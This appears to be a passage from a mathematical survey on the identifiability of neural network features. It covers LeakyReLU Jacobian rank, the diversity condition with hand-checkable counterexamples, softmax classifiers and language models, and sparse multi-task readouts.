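The network (h(x₁ + x₂), h(x₁ − x₂)) from the first section has one layer, and W₁ has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). At the input (1, 2), with α = 0.1, V₁ has diagonal entries 1 and 0.1. V₁W₁ is then the Jacobian given in that section.

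Since α is positive, every V_l is invertible, and each factor V_l W_l has full rank. If the widths never increase, each factor is onto, so the product is too. If the widths never decrease, each factor is one-to-one, so the product is too. In both cases, J has full rank.

Khemakhem and colleagues prove this with singular values. The smallest singular value of a square or tall matrix is the smallest factor by which it can multiply a vector's length; for a wide matrix, the same is true of its transpose. For matrices with ordered widths, the smallest singular value of a product is at least the product of the smallest singular values. The smallest singular value of J is therefore at least α^L times the product of the weight matrices' smallest singular values, which also bounds how close J can come to losing rank.

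The bound can be very small. In a ten-layer network with identity weights, no biases and α = 0.1, an input with only negative coordinates shrinks by a factor of 10¹⁰. The Jacobian there has full rank, but the features barely change with the input. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Khemakhem and colleagues suspected that a robust version of the theory would need weight matrices that are well-conditioned as well as invertible.

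The formula for J leaves out inputs where some pre-activation is zero. These normally lie on finitely many hyperplanes and so have zero volume. The published proof rules out larger exceptions on the grounds that a full-rank matrix has no zero row. This holds when the layers get narrower but can fail when they get wider, since the matrix with rows (1) and (0) has full rank. A pre-activation can therefore be zero throughout a region. The result still holds because such a unit outputs zero on that region, so either slope factor gives the correct derivative. The Jacobian therefore exists and has full rank almost everywhere, which is more than the theorems need, as they require full rank at only one point.

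### Bottlenecks and wide hidden layers

When a network's widths shrink and then grow, full-rank weight matrices don't guarantee a full-rank Jacobian. For example, suppose a network with widths 2-1-2 has a hidden unit that computes t = h(x₁ + x₂) and outputs that compute h(t) and h(2t + 1). Both weight matrices have rank 1, the highest possible for their shapes. But both features depend only on x₁ + x₂, so the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1) have the same features, and the Jacobian has rank at most 1 instead of 2. Its rank can't exceed 1 for any other choice of weights either, because both outputs depend only on t.

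A hidden layer that is wider than its neighbours can make the Jacobian lose rank, but only for exceptional weights. In a 1-2-1 network, for example, both hidden units could compute h(x) and have output weights 1 and −1, which makes the output constant. For each pattern of slope factors, the Jacobian loses rank only if certain polynomials in the weights are zero, and there are finitely many patterns. So if no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, almost every choice of weights gives a full-rank Jacobian.

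The simulations by Khemakhem and colleagues used networks with five inputs, hidden layers of 32 units and five features. The proposition does not cover these widths, but the polynomial argument does if we treat batch normalisation as a fixed rescaling.

They also trained a plain network on handwritten digits. Its widths satisfy the proposition, narrowing from 784 pixels through 512, 384 and 256 units to the features. With 50 features, transferring pretrained features made no measurable difference to its denoising error on unseen digits, which was about 14.0 either way. A convolutional network with the same output size reached 2.95 with pretrained features and 4.22 without them. Their comparisons of features between retrained networks used convolutional architectures, which the proposition does not cover, so they do not test it.

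### Surjectivity and a final ReLU

The proof of identifiability up to permutation and scaling that uses squared features requires f to be surjective. This holds if the layer widths never increase, because a full-rank matrix with no more rows than columns is surjective and LeakyReLU maps the real line onto itself. If a hidden layer is wider than the layer before it, f may not be surjective even when its Jacobian has full rank. For example, with widths 1-2-1 and α = 0.1, the function h(x) + h(−x) equals 0.9|x|, whose slope is never zero but which never takes a negative value. The polynomial argument in the previous section still works in such cases, because it only needs the feature values to contain a small ball, and a full-rank Jacobian guarantees this.

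The other route requires the features to take every value in the nonnegative orthant. Applying a ReLU to each output of a surjective network achieves this, since ReLU maps the real line onto the nonnegative numbers. But the ReLU also sets a row of the Jacobian to zero wherever an output pre-activation is negative, as in the two-feature example from the first section.

The weaker condition of full rank at one point is essential here. The pre-activations of the outputs take every combination of values, so they are all positive on some region. The final ReLU changes nothing in that region, and f has a full-rank Jacobian at almost every point of it. The other network f′ is also differentiable at almost every point, so we can differentiate f(x) = A f′(x) + c at a point where f has full rank and conclude that A is invertible.

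A final ReLU also makes the integral Z(y) infinite for every y, a problem the proposition does not address. In the example, both features are zero wherever x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both negative, so the energy is zero throughout a wedge of infinite area. The same happens for any such network on the whole input space. Removing the ReLU does not help if the energy uses the features without their squares, because a surjective f gives negative energy on a set of infinite volume. On a bounded set of inputs, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1, Z(y) is finite, but the features no longer fill the orthant.

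One way to make the integral finite is to multiply the density by a factor that decays quickly, such as exp(−|x|²). The features of a LeakyReLU network grow at most in proportion to |x|, so the quadratic term dominates when |x| is large. With squared features, no such factor is needed if every layer has the same width as the input and g gives every squared feature a positive coefficient.

### What the diversity condition requires of g

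The diversity condition is equivalent to saying that the output functions g₁, …, g_n are independent together with the constant.

To prove it, fix any y₀ and take the differences g(y) − g(y₀) for all y. If they span the n-dimensional space, some n of them are linearly independent and the condition holds. If they do not, some nonzero vector v is perpendicular to all of them. Then v·g(y) = v·g(y₀) for every y, so v·g is constant. Conversely, if v·g is constant for some nonzero v, then v is perpendicular to every difference for any choice of y₀, so the differences cannot span the space.

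The same argument without y₀ shows that the outputs are linearly independent exactly when the vectors g(y) themselves span the space. This weaker property is enough for the energy-based model as the previous section defined it. The equation between the two models' log-densities has no term that depends on x alone, so the subtraction is unnecessary. One can take n values of y with linearly independent vectors g(y₁), …, g(y_n), stack the equations and invert the matrix to get the affine relation as before. With K labels, the plain model can therefore have K identifiable features, one more than the theorem's condition allows.

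The stronger property is necessary when the model also learns a factor that depends only on x, such as a decaying factor with adjustable parameters. The subtraction must then remove that factor. A classifier also needs the subtraction, because its normalising constant depends on x.

The two versions of the second proposition also differ in the network's last layer, which is linear in the main text of Khemakhem and colleagues but ends in LeakyReLU in the appendix. This makes no difference for f. For g, a linear last layer that widens always violates the diversity condition, because every difference g(y) − g(y₀) is W_L times a vector with fewer entries than the output. For example, if three linear outputs are computed from two hidden units, all the differences g(y) − g(y₀) lie in a plane. Khemakhem and colleagues make this point about networks with no activations, but a widening linear last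 layer is enough to cause the failure. The proposition can therefore hold only in the appendix's version.

### The proof by sign patterns

The appendix proves that the outputs of g are linearly independent, starting with a single layer of n units h(a_i·y + b_i). The pre-activation of unit i is zero on a hyperplane, and the n hyperplanes cut the input space into regions. On each region, every unit has a fixed slope factor, 1 or α.

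The first step of the proof is to find n regions whose slope factors form an invertible n × n matrix S, with one row per region and one column per unit. This step is an induction on the number of units. Suppose there are already k suitable regions for the first k units. The hyperplane of the next unit cuts one of these regions in two. The two halves have the same slope factors for the old units but different ones for the new unit, so using both halves gives an invertible matrix with one more row and column. For two units, this can give the rows (1, 1) and (1, α), with determinant α − 1.

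Now suppose that v₁g₁ + … + v_n g_n is zero everywhere. Its gradient on region k is

S_k1 v₁a₁ + … + S_kn v_n a_n = 0.

Because S is invertible, these n equations imply that every v_i a_i is zero. Since no a_i is zero, every v_i must be zero. The gradient of a constant is zero, so the same calculation proves the stronger property that the features and the constant function are linearly independent together.

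For deeper networks, the appendix repeats the argument using the previous layer's functions in place of the input coordinates. The proof of the proposition then uses only plain independence. It assumes that g(y₀) = 0, on the grounds that subtracting g(y₀) leaves another network of the same kind. With LeakyReLU on the outputs, the result generally isn't a network of the same kind, because the subtraction comes after the activation. This error wouldn't matter if the gradient calculation worked at every layer, but two other steps fail.

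The more serious assumption is that the new unit's zero set cuts one of the chosen regions. It can fail with one input, where two units can have the same zero set, and in deeper layers, where a unit's pre-activation may never be zero.

The deeper argument also assumes that the hidden functions' gradients are independent even when their coefficients change from region to region. Independence of the functions only rules out nontrivial combinations that equal zero with the same coefficients everywhere. Take the hidden functions h(y) and h(−y), with α = 0.1. For positive y, their slopes are 1 and −0.1, so 0.1 times the first slope plus the second is zero. For negative y, the same combination is 0.01 − 1 = −0.99. The functions are independent, but their slopes are constant on each half-line, so some coefficients that aren't all zero cancel them there.

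### Networks that meet the assumptions and fail

The simplest network that meets the conditions but has linearly dependent features has one input, two outputs and no biases. With weights 1 and 2, it computes g(y) = (h(y), h(2y)), where h is LeakyReLU. The weight matrix has full rank, and its rows are nonzero, which is all the extra condition requires when there is one input. But h(2y) = 2h(y), so the second output is twice the first.

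The energy is then h(y)(f₁(x) + 2f₂(x)), which determines only one weighted sum of the features, as with the proportional rates in the previous section. *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (2026) uses this scaling property of plain ReLU in its proof to remove redundant units that share a hyperplane.

With two or more inputs, a single layer cannot fail this way, because the condition on the rows ensures that no two rows are proportional, so no two units share a hyperplane. A second layer can fail in a different way.

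Take widths 1-2-3 and α = 0.1. The hidden units are h(y) and h(−y). The second layer has rows (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and all its biases are 1. Any two of these rows are linearly independent, so the network meets every assumption. For positive y, the hidden units have the values y and −0.1y. For negative y, they have the values −0.1|y| and |y|. Every second-layer pre-activation is therefore 1 plus a nonnegative number, so none of these units ever switches to its smaller slope. The last activation does nothing, and the outputs are

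g₁ = 1 + h(y) + h(−y), g₂ = 1 + h(y) + 2h(−y), g₃ = 1 + 2h(y) + h(−y).

It follows that g₂ + g₃ − 3g₁ = −1 for every y, so the differences of g span only two dimensions. The diversity condition therefore fails, even though the outputs are linearly independent.

Adding a fourth row, (1, 3), with bias 1, gives g₄ = 1 + h(y) + 3h(−y). Any two of the four rows are still linearly independent, but g₄ = 2g₂ − g₁, so the four features are not even linearly independent.

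| y | g₁ | g₂ | g₃ | g₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

In the version with four outputs, adding q(x)·(1, −2, 0, 1) to the features f(x) leaves the energy unchanged for any function q, so the features are not identifiable up to an affine map. In the version with three, adding q(x)·(−3, 1, 1) changes the energy by −q(x). In the plain model this changes the density, and the features are still identifiable up to an affine map. They are not if the model also learns a factor that depends only on x, because that factor can cancel the change.

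Khemakhem and colleagues observe that randomly initialised weight matrices, trained with stochastic updates, almost certainly have full rank. Ranks therefore don't need checking, but the second-layer failure can still occur. If all the weights and biases in the 1-2-3 network change slightly, the second-layer pre-activations stay positive and the differences still span at most two dimensions. The failing networks therefore occupy a positive volume in the space of weights, so a random choice of weights can produce one. The failure in the example with weights 1 and 2 is more fragile, since a small bias on one unit separates the kinks.

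More generally, output units that never switch are affine functions of the last hidden layer. If that layer has k units and more than k output units never switch, the diversity condition fails. If more than k + 1 never switch, linear independence fails too.

None of the four NeurIPS reviewers of Khemakhem and colleagues questions this proposition. One reports verifying the theorems, but calls the full-rank requirement on the weight matrices and their submatrices "a bit artificial" and asks why such conditions might be necessary. The paper's proceedings page lists the reviews, the author response and a supplement, but no correction. The counterexamples are direct calculations that can be checked by hand.

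### A kink that no other output shares

The proposition becomes true if, for each output g_i, there is a point where g_i is not differentiable but all the other outputs are. Suppose v₁g₁ + … + v_n g_n were constant with some v_i nonzero. Then g_i would equal a constant plus a linear combination of the other outputs, so it would be differentiable wherever they all are, which contradicts the condition. Every coefficient is therefore zero, so the outputs and the constant function 1 are linearly independent. The argument works at any depth and does not depend on the ranks of the weight matrices.

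*Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (2018) proved this result for a single layer two years before the work of Khemakhem and colleagues. It shows that units with different hyperplanes, together with the constant function 1, are linearly independent for any slope in [0, 1). The proof finds a point on each hyperplane that lies on none of the others. Such a point exists because finitely many hyperplanes cannot cover a different one.

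Changing the second-layer biases from 1 to −1, while keeping the weights the same, makes all four outputs in the larger example satisfy the diversity condition. The pre-activations are now negative near y = 0 and positive far from it, so each output switches twice, at about −1.11 and 1.11 for g₁, −0.53 and 1.25 for g₂, −1.25 and 0.53 for g₃, and −0.34 and 1.43 for g₄. The condition holds because all eight points are different. In the smaller example, replacing h(2y) with h(2y + 1) moves one kink from 0 to −0.5 and has the same effect.

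The kinks must also lie within the range of y. If y varied only between −0.3 and 0.3, none of the four repaired outputs would switch, and they would again be linearly dependent. When y is a label, g matters only at finitely many points, so kinks are uninformative, but one can check the vectors directly. In their simulations, Khemakhem and colleagues replaced g with a learned table of eight vectors of length five, one for each time segment, and the condition was that the differences between those vectors span five dimensions.

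An output unit that takes both positive and negative pre-activations normally has a private kink. If all the other weights are fixed and only this unit's bias varies, its zero set can overlap a whole piece of another kink for at most one value of the bias, because its pre-activation must be zero along that piece. There are finitely many pieces, so all but finitely many biases avoid an overlap. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) uses a similar property of plain ReLU networks: for generic weights, the zero sets of different units cross at an angle instead of coinciding. In practice, the condition to check is therefore that each output unit switches somewhere in the range of y.

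For exceptional weights, a unit's pre-activation can change sign without producing a kink in the network's output. With α = 0.1, the function h(−h(−t)) equals 0.1t for every t. Both units' pre-activations change sign at t = 0, but their changes of slope cancel. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) notes that the points where a ReLU network is not differentiable are often only part of the set where some unit's pre-activation is zero.

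Private kinks are sufficient for linear independence but not necessary. The functions h(y) and h(−y) share their only kink, yet they and the constant function are linearly independent. Their slopes jump by the same amount at y = 0, so the kink cancels in h(y) − h(−y), which equals 1.1y. In the failing example, the kink also cancels in h(2y) − 2h(y), but the result is zero. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that the kink hyperplanes of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, and the size of the bend at each, determine the function only up to an added affine function. Kinks alone therefore cannot distinguish these two cases. When outputs share kinks, one also has to check whether the affine function left after the kinks cancel is constant.

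Some smooth activations avoid the problem of units that never switch. In *Linear Independence of Generalized Neurons and Related Functions*, Zhang (2024) constructs an analytic activation, meaning one that equals its power series near every point. With this activation, the units in a layer at any depth are linearly independent exactly when no two have the same incoming weights and bias (counting constant inputs as part of the bias), at most one is constant, and any constant unit is nonzero. The activation grows so fast that different units grow at different rates along a line, so the others cannot cancel the fastest-growing one.

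Zhang then extends the result to most analytic activations, provided the weights stay within a bounded set. Since one of the units may be constant, the result also implies that the other units and the constant function are together linearly independent. LeakyReLU is not analytic because it consists of two straight pieces. A unit that stays on one piece adds no nonlinearity of its own, which is how the 1-2-3 network could have three different outputs whose differences span only a plane.

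## Softmax classifiers and language models: features fixed up to a linear map

The energy-based models of the previous sections give the density of an input x for each value of y. Classifiers and language models work in the other direction. They take an input x and give a probability to each possible label y:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of exp(f(x)·g(y)) over all labels, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This formula is the softmax, and the dot products f(x)·g(y) are the labels' scores. In an image classifier, f is the network up to its last hidden layer, and g(y) is the vector of output weights for label y. In a language model such as GPT-2, x is the text so far and y is the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

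Roeder and colleagues show that some contrastive methods have the same form. In Contrastive Predictive Coding, for example, a network takes one patch of an image and has to pick out another patch of the same image from candidates that include patches of other images. The candidates are the labels, and g is also a network.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose two networks have the same labels and the same number of features, n, and the first satisfies the diversity condition. Here the condition requires both the vectors f(x) and the differences g(y) − g(y₀) to span the n-dimensional feature space, where y₀ is any fixed reference label. If both networks give the same p(y|x) for every x and y, then their features are related by f(x) = A f′(x) for an invertible matrix A. Roeder and colleagues proved this in 2020, assuming that the label vectors of both networks were diverse. Nielsen and colleagues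 require only one network to satisfy the condition. The two networks can have different architectures and depths.

The proof starts from the log-odds of a label, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by that of y₀. Both probabilities contain the same Z(x), so it cancels:

log(p(y|x) / p(y₀|x)) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

The left side is the same for both networks. If we choose n labels whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent and stack the equations as before, we get L f(x) = L′ f′(x), so f(x) = A f′(x) with A = L⁻¹L′. A is invertible because its outputs f(x) span the whole space.

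To relate the label vectors, substitute A f′(x) for f(x) in the log-odds. For every x and y,

f′(x)·(Aᵀ(g(y) − g(y₀)) − (g′(y) − g′(y₀))) = 0.

The vectors f′(x) span the whole space because A is invertible, so the expression in the outer brackets is zero. The differences between label vectors therefore satisfy g(y) − g(y₀) = A⁻ᵀ(g′(y) − g′(y₀)). Conversely, any two networks related in this way have the same log-odds, and so the same distribution.

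### Why the features have no shift

In the energy-based model, the features could also differ by a shift, which came from the normalising constants Z(y). Here the two labels share the same Z(x), so it cancels and leaves no shift.

The shift ambiguity is in the label vectors g(y), not in the features f(x). Adding a vector c to every g(y) multiplies all the numerators by the same factor, exp(f(x)·c), which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same. Adding c to every f(x) multiplies the numerator for label y by exp(c·g(y)). Under the diversity condition, this factor differs between labels, so the probabilities change.

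In an appendix, Roeder and colleagues conclude that g(y) = B g′(y) for a matrix B, overlooking that the label vectors can all be shifted by the same vector. Suppose three labels have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and add (1, 1) to each. The probabilities stay the same, but no matrix turns (0, 0) into (1, 1). Nielsen and colleagues include the shift in their version.

Many classifiers also add an adjustable number b(y), called a bias, to each label's score. The features can then shift, because replacing f(x) by f(x) + c and b(y) by b(y) − c·g(y) leaves every score unchanged. The same subtraction now gives f(x) = A f′(x) + c, which is affine equivalence.

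### Two features and three labels

Suppose a classifier without biases has two features and the labels bird, cat and dog. A second classifier has the label vectors in the last column.

| Label | g(y) | g(y) − g(bird) | g′(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Cat | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Dog | (1, 3) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

L has rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), and L′ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 2). A = L⁻¹L′ therefore has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so the two classifiers give the same probabilities exactly when f′ = (f₁ − f₂, f₂). For a photograph with f(x) = (3, 1), this requires f′(x) = (2, 1). The first classifier then gives bird, cat and dog the scores 4, 7 and 6, and the second gives them 0, 3 and 2. Each score is 4 lower in the second classifier, so both give the probabilities 3.5%, 70.5% and 25.9%.

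Without the dog label, the only log-odds left are those of cat against bird, which equal f₁. Replacing f₂ with its cube, or with the brightness of the photograph, would then leave every probability unchanged, but no matrix would relate the new features to the original ones.

### Why 10 classes cannot fix 512 features

As before, the diversity condition needs at least n + 1 labels. The widely used image network ResNet-18 has 512 features. A classifier with that many features and 10 classes has only nine label differences, so at least 503 dimensions of the feature space are perpendicular to all of them. If v is a vector in one of these directions, the features f(x) + q(x)v give the same probabilities as f(x) for any function q.

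The 1,000 classes in the ImageNet photograph collection are enough for a vision transformer with 768 features but not for a ResNet-50 with 2,048. Language models easily have enough labels, since each token is a label and even the smallest GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens for 768 features. The label vectors may still fail to span the space, but Roeder and colleagues point out that randomly initialised vectors almost certainly span it.

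### What remains without the diversity condition

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition and allows the two networks to have different numbers of features. It shows that the distribution still fixes one part of the features up to an invertible linear map, but does not constrain the rest.

To find the fixed part, let F be the span of the vectors f(x), and project every label difference g(y) − g(y₀) onto F. The projections span a subspace M of F. The component of f(x) perpendicular to M has zero dot product with every label difference, so it has no effect on the probabilities. Marconato and colleagues call the dimension of M the model's effective complexity. This dimension equals the rank of a table of log-odds with one row per input and one column per label, so two networks that produce the same distribution have the same effective complexity.

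If k is the effective complexity, we can choose k labels whose log-odds are linearly independent as functions of x. In each network, these log-odds are an invertible linear function of the projection of f(x) onto M. Both networks have the same log-odds, so each network's projected features are an invertible linear function of the other's. The label differences are similarly related after projection onto the part of their space that the features can reach.

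For the classifier with 10 classes and 512 features, the distribution therefore fixes a part of the features with at most nine dimensions. The fixed part can also have fewer dimensions than either the features or the label differences span. If every feature vector has the form (f₁, f₂, 0) and every label difference the form (g₁, 0, g₃), each set can span two dimensions, but their dot product is f₁g₁. The effective complexity is then 1, and f₂ and g₃ can take any values without changing the distribution.

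### Linear properties that equivalent language models share

Researchers often find that a language model's features encode some property of a text linearly. Marconato and colleagues ask when such a finding must hold for every model with the same next-token distribution.

Suppose s is a text and q is the question "Is the text written in English?". Given s followed by q, a language model assigns some log-odds to "yes" against "no". In some models, a linear probe might compute these log-odds from f(s), the features of the text before the question. An equivalent model assigns the same log-odds, because it has the same output distribution. If the probe uses only the part of f(s) in M, its score is also a linear function of the other model's features, so either all the equivalent models have such a probe or none do.

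The restriction to M matters. Suppose the log-odds equal f₃(s), where f₃ is a feature that the output layer ignores. Another model with the same next-token distribution could have f₃ = 0 for every text, and a linear probe on that model might be unable to recover the log-odds. Under the diversity condition, M is the whole feature space, so this problem cannot arise.

Marconato and colleagues prove the result for a more general property, relational linearity, in which the relevant features of s followed by q are an affine function of the features of s. The result about probes follows from this more general result.

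Another well-known pattern concerns the token vectors. The difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" may be parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Under the diversity condition, this holds exactly when

log(p(easy|x) / p(easiest|x)) = β log(p(lucky|x) / p(luckiest|x))

for some nonzero number β and every text x. Since this is a statement about probabilities, equivalent models share it. It is also very demanding, because the same β has to work for every text, including those where only one of the two pairs would make sense. Without diversity, the equation guarantees only that the differences are parallel within the part of the label space that affects the probabilities. Their other components can point in different directions.

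Researchers often see parallel differences when they plot a model's vectors along their principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. If the parts of the vectors that don't affect the probabilities were large, they would dominate these plots and could hide the pattern. Marconato and colleagues infer that these parts are small in practice. Equality of distributions does not explain why, so they suggest that the models may satisfy the diversity condition, or that the architecture or training algorithm makes some of the equivalent solutions more likely than others.

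The results also require the two models to have the same vocabulary and exactly the same distribution. Training on the same text does not guarantee identical distributions, even with unlimited data. For example, a softmax gives every token a positive probability, so it cannot exactly match a source of text in which some sequences never occur.

### Recovering the true latent variables

Everything so far compares two networks. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, compare a trained classifier with the latent variables that generated its data. They assume the following:

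- The latents form a vector z of length 1 with d coordinates, so z lies on a sphere.
- Each class c has a vector v_c, also of length 1, and the differences between these vectors span all d dimensions.
- Within class c, the density of z is proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on the sphere with its peak at v_c. A larger κ makes the peak narrower.
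- The input x is a continuous function of z, and different latents never give the same input.
- The classifier has d features and a linear output layer, and training finds the global minimum of the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p(y|x) for the correct labels.

Under these assumptions, the learned features are a linear function of z. The theorem about two networks explains why. The normalising constant of the von Mises–Fisher density depends on κ but not on v_c, so it is the same for every class. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule then gives

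p(c|x) = exp(κ z·v_c) / Σ exp(κ z·v_c′),

where the sum is over all classes c′. This is a softmax model with features κz and label vectors v_c, and it satisfies the diversity condition. At its global minimum, cross-entropy training reproduces these probabilities exactly. The true process can therefore take the place of one of the two networks, and f(x) must equal κz times an invertible matrix.

The strongest assumption is that the class probabilities depend on every latent. With d + 1 suitable classes, one could compute all of z from the probabilities alone. This assumption is unlikely to hold if the task is to name the shape in a drawing and one of the latents is the shape's position, since moving a square doesn't change its class. Reizinger and colleagues note that some latents, such as an object's orientation in three dimensions, do not fit the geometry of a sphere.

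Simulations with 1,000 samples tested the result by measuring how much of the variance in the true latents a linear regression on the learned features could explain (R²). The baseline had five latents, 100 classes and κ = 10.

| Change from the baseline | R² |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| 10 latents | 97.2% |
| 20 latents | 82.1% |
| 10 classes | 97.5% |
| κ = 50 | 65.5% |
| Normal distribution within classes | 99.6% |
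| Laplace distribution within classes | 85.4% |

The first five settings satisfy the assumptions about the data, so the low scores for 20 latents and for κ = 50 must come from limited data or imperfect training. The last two settings violate the assumptions. The high score for the normal distribution may not indicate robustness, because normal distributions with equal variance, centred on vectors of length 1, also give log-odds that are linear in z. The Laplace distribution does not give linear log-odds, and it scored lower.

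Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks with 512 features to classify objects in artificial images. On dSprites, a set of drawings of three shapes, a linear readout of a ResNet-18's features predicted horizontal position with a correlation of 0.99, though the raw pixels already gave 0.92. On Shapes 3D, the correlation for the viewing angle rose from 0.04 with pixels to 0.93 with features.

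The theorem does not explain these results, because three labels fix at most two dimensions of the features, and a perfect classifier of shapes could discard position. Something else about the networks or their training must have preserved the information in a linear form.

The same problem affects their test on photographs, which used linear classifiers to predict human annotations such as "darker" from the features of two ImageNet networks. The ResNet-50, which has too few labels for the theorem, did slightly better than the vision transformer, which has enough. Reizinger and colleagues also acknowledge that the annotations are probably not the true latents.

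### Earlier layers

The theorem covers only the features that enter the dot product, those of the last layer before the softmax. Suppose an earlier layer computes a vector h(x), and the rest of the network computes f(x) from it. Another network could compute the cube of each entry of h(x), then take cube roots and continue in the same way. Its last-layer features and probabilities would be the same, but its earlier layer would not be affinely related to h(x).

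In 2020, Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the models' last layers were more linearly similar to one another than three earlier layers were. This fits the theorem but does not directly test it, because the models had different numbers of features and did not have identical distributions.

Identifying the features of earlier layers requires restricting the part of the network that follows them. Nelson and colleagues assume that this part stretches or shrinks distances between nearby points by a factor of at most 1 + L. If the network's outputs are also identifiable, the earlier layer's features are identifiable up to rotations, reflections and shifts, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). This factor is 0.14 for L = 0.01 and 0.46 for L = 0.1, so the error grows quickly even when the distortion is small. They say that the condition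 on distances is hard to test in practice.

### Why no individual feature stands out

None of these results identifies an individual feature, even in the last layer. The rotation ambiguity of the dot product remains, and more data or more labels would not remove it, because the mixed features also satisfy the diversity condition. In the example with three animals, the probabilities give no reason to prefer f₁ over f₁ − f₂, the corresponding feature of the second classifier. The feature f₁ measures the evidence for cat against bird, and f₁ − f₂ is that evidence minus half the log-odds of dog against bird.

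Fixing the lengths of the label vectors removes some of the ambiguity. Reizinger and colleagues study a version of their model that treats each training example as its own class. They show that if the label vectors have length 1, the features are determined up to rotation, reflection and a common scale. A rotation can still mix all the features together.

Nelson and colleagues instead apply independent component analysis (ICA) to the features after training, which looks for linear combinations that are as statistically independent as possible. This can select a particular set of axes, but it does so through the independence criterion, not the softmax. Another option is to restrict the label vectors, for example by requiring most of their entries to be zero, since mixing the features would usually destroy this sparsity.

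## Sparse readouts that fix the individual features

If each label depends on only a few features, a mixture of two features usually affects every label that either of them affected, so the label vectors need more nonzero entries. Requiring as few nonzero entries as possible can therefore rule out mixing and leave only permutation and scaling undetermined.

*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem of this kind for a network with one feature extractor and a separate linear readout for each of many tasks. The readouts must be sparse, because without sparsity, linear tasks determine only the subspace they depend on, as *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) shows.

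### Counting weights before and after a rotation

Suppose a network has three features, and each of three tasks predicts a number from a weighted sum of two of them. A second network rotates the first two features, so that f′₁ = 0.8f₁ + 0.6f₂ and f′₂ = −0.6f₁ + 0.8f₂, and keeps f′₃ = f₃. The second network needs the weights in the fourth column to make the same predictions.

| Task | Original weights | Nonzero | Weights after rotation | Nonzero |
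|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3, 0) | 2 | (5, 0, 0) | 1 |
| B | (5, 0, 5) | 2 | (4, −3, 5) | 3 |
| C | (0, 5, 5) | 2 | (3, 4, 5) | 3 |

The total number of nonzero weights rises from six to seven. Task A needs one fewer because f′₁ combines f₁ and f₂ in the same 4 to 3 ratio as the task does. Tasks B and C each used only one of f₁ and f₂, and now need both f′₁ and f′₂. A fourth task with weights (5, 5, 0) would get (7, 1, 0), which has the same number of nonzero weights.

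Other mixtures give sparser readouts than this rotation. The second network could use the three predictions as its features, each a mixture of two original features. Each task would then need only one weight, for a total of three. Lachapelle and colleagues give a similar example, in which three tasks still use two features each after all the features have been mixed. Sparsity can identify the original features only if there are more tasks than features.

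### The multi-task theorem

In the model of Lachapelle and colleagues, all tasks share a feature extractor f. Each task has its own readout matrix W, with one column per feature, and the distribution of its label depends on W f(x). A task uses feature j if column j of W has a nonzero entry. W has one row for a regression task and several for classification. With a softmax, one class's score must be fixed at zero, because the theorem requires the label probabilities to determine the scores.

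The theorem assumes infinitely many tasks, whose readouts come from a probability distribution with three properties:

- The rows of the readouts span the n-dimensional feature space, and so do the feature vectors f(x).
- Among tasks that use the same set of features, any fixed combination of the used columns, with coefficients not all zero, is nonzero with probability 1. Normally distributed weights have this property, but a finite list of readouts does not.
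- For every two features i and j, some tasks use i but not j.

Suppose a second network, with features f′, predicts every task as well as the first, and its readouts use no more features on average. Then its features equal the first network's up to permutation and scaling. There is no shift because the readouts have no constant term.

1. The first property gives f(x) = A f′(x) for an invertible matrix A, by the same argument as for softmax models. The second network's readout for each task is WA.

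2. Column j of WA is a combination of the columns of W, with coefficients from column j of A. By the second property, it is nonzero whenever the task uses some feature i with A_ij ≠ 0.

3. The determinant of A is a sum of products, each of which takes one entry from every row and column. Since A is invertible, at least one product is nonzero, so we can number the features of f′ to make every A_jj nonzero. Any task that uses feature j of the first network then also uses feature j of the second.

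4. The second network's readouts therefore use at least as many features as the first's. By assumption they use no more on average, so both networks must use exactly the same features in every task.

5. Suppose A_ij were nonzero for two different features i and j. By the third property, some task uses i but not j in the first network. By step 2, it would use j in the second, which contradicts step 4. So A has no nonzero entries off the diagonal in this numbering, and it is a scaled permutation matrix in the original one.

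The proof does not require the features to be independent, and different inputs may have the same features.

### Sets of tasks that leave features mixed

The third property fails if two features always occur together. Suppose there are six features and every task uses {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5, 6}. Replacing f₁ and f₂ with their sum and difference then adds no nonzero weights, because the tasks that used both old features use both new ones, and the other tasks still use neither.

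It also fails if every task that uses feature 2 uses feature 1 as well, even if some tasks use feature 1 alone. The identity

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ = (w₁ + w₂)f₁ + w₂(f₂ − f₁)

shows that f₂ − f₁ can replace f₂ without adding weights. Feature 1 is still identifiable here, but feature 2 is not. *CausalBind* (2026), which models how molecules bind to proteins, uses a similar condition in its own identifiability theorem. It requires the sets of interacting features to form an antichain, a collection in which no set contains another.

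When each task uses a random subset of the features, these failures quickly become unlikely as the number of tasks grows. If each task independently uses each of n features with probability p, the chance that T tasks violate the third property is at most n(n − 1)(1 − p(1 − p))ᵀ. For six features and p = 1/2, this bound is below 1% with 28 tasks.

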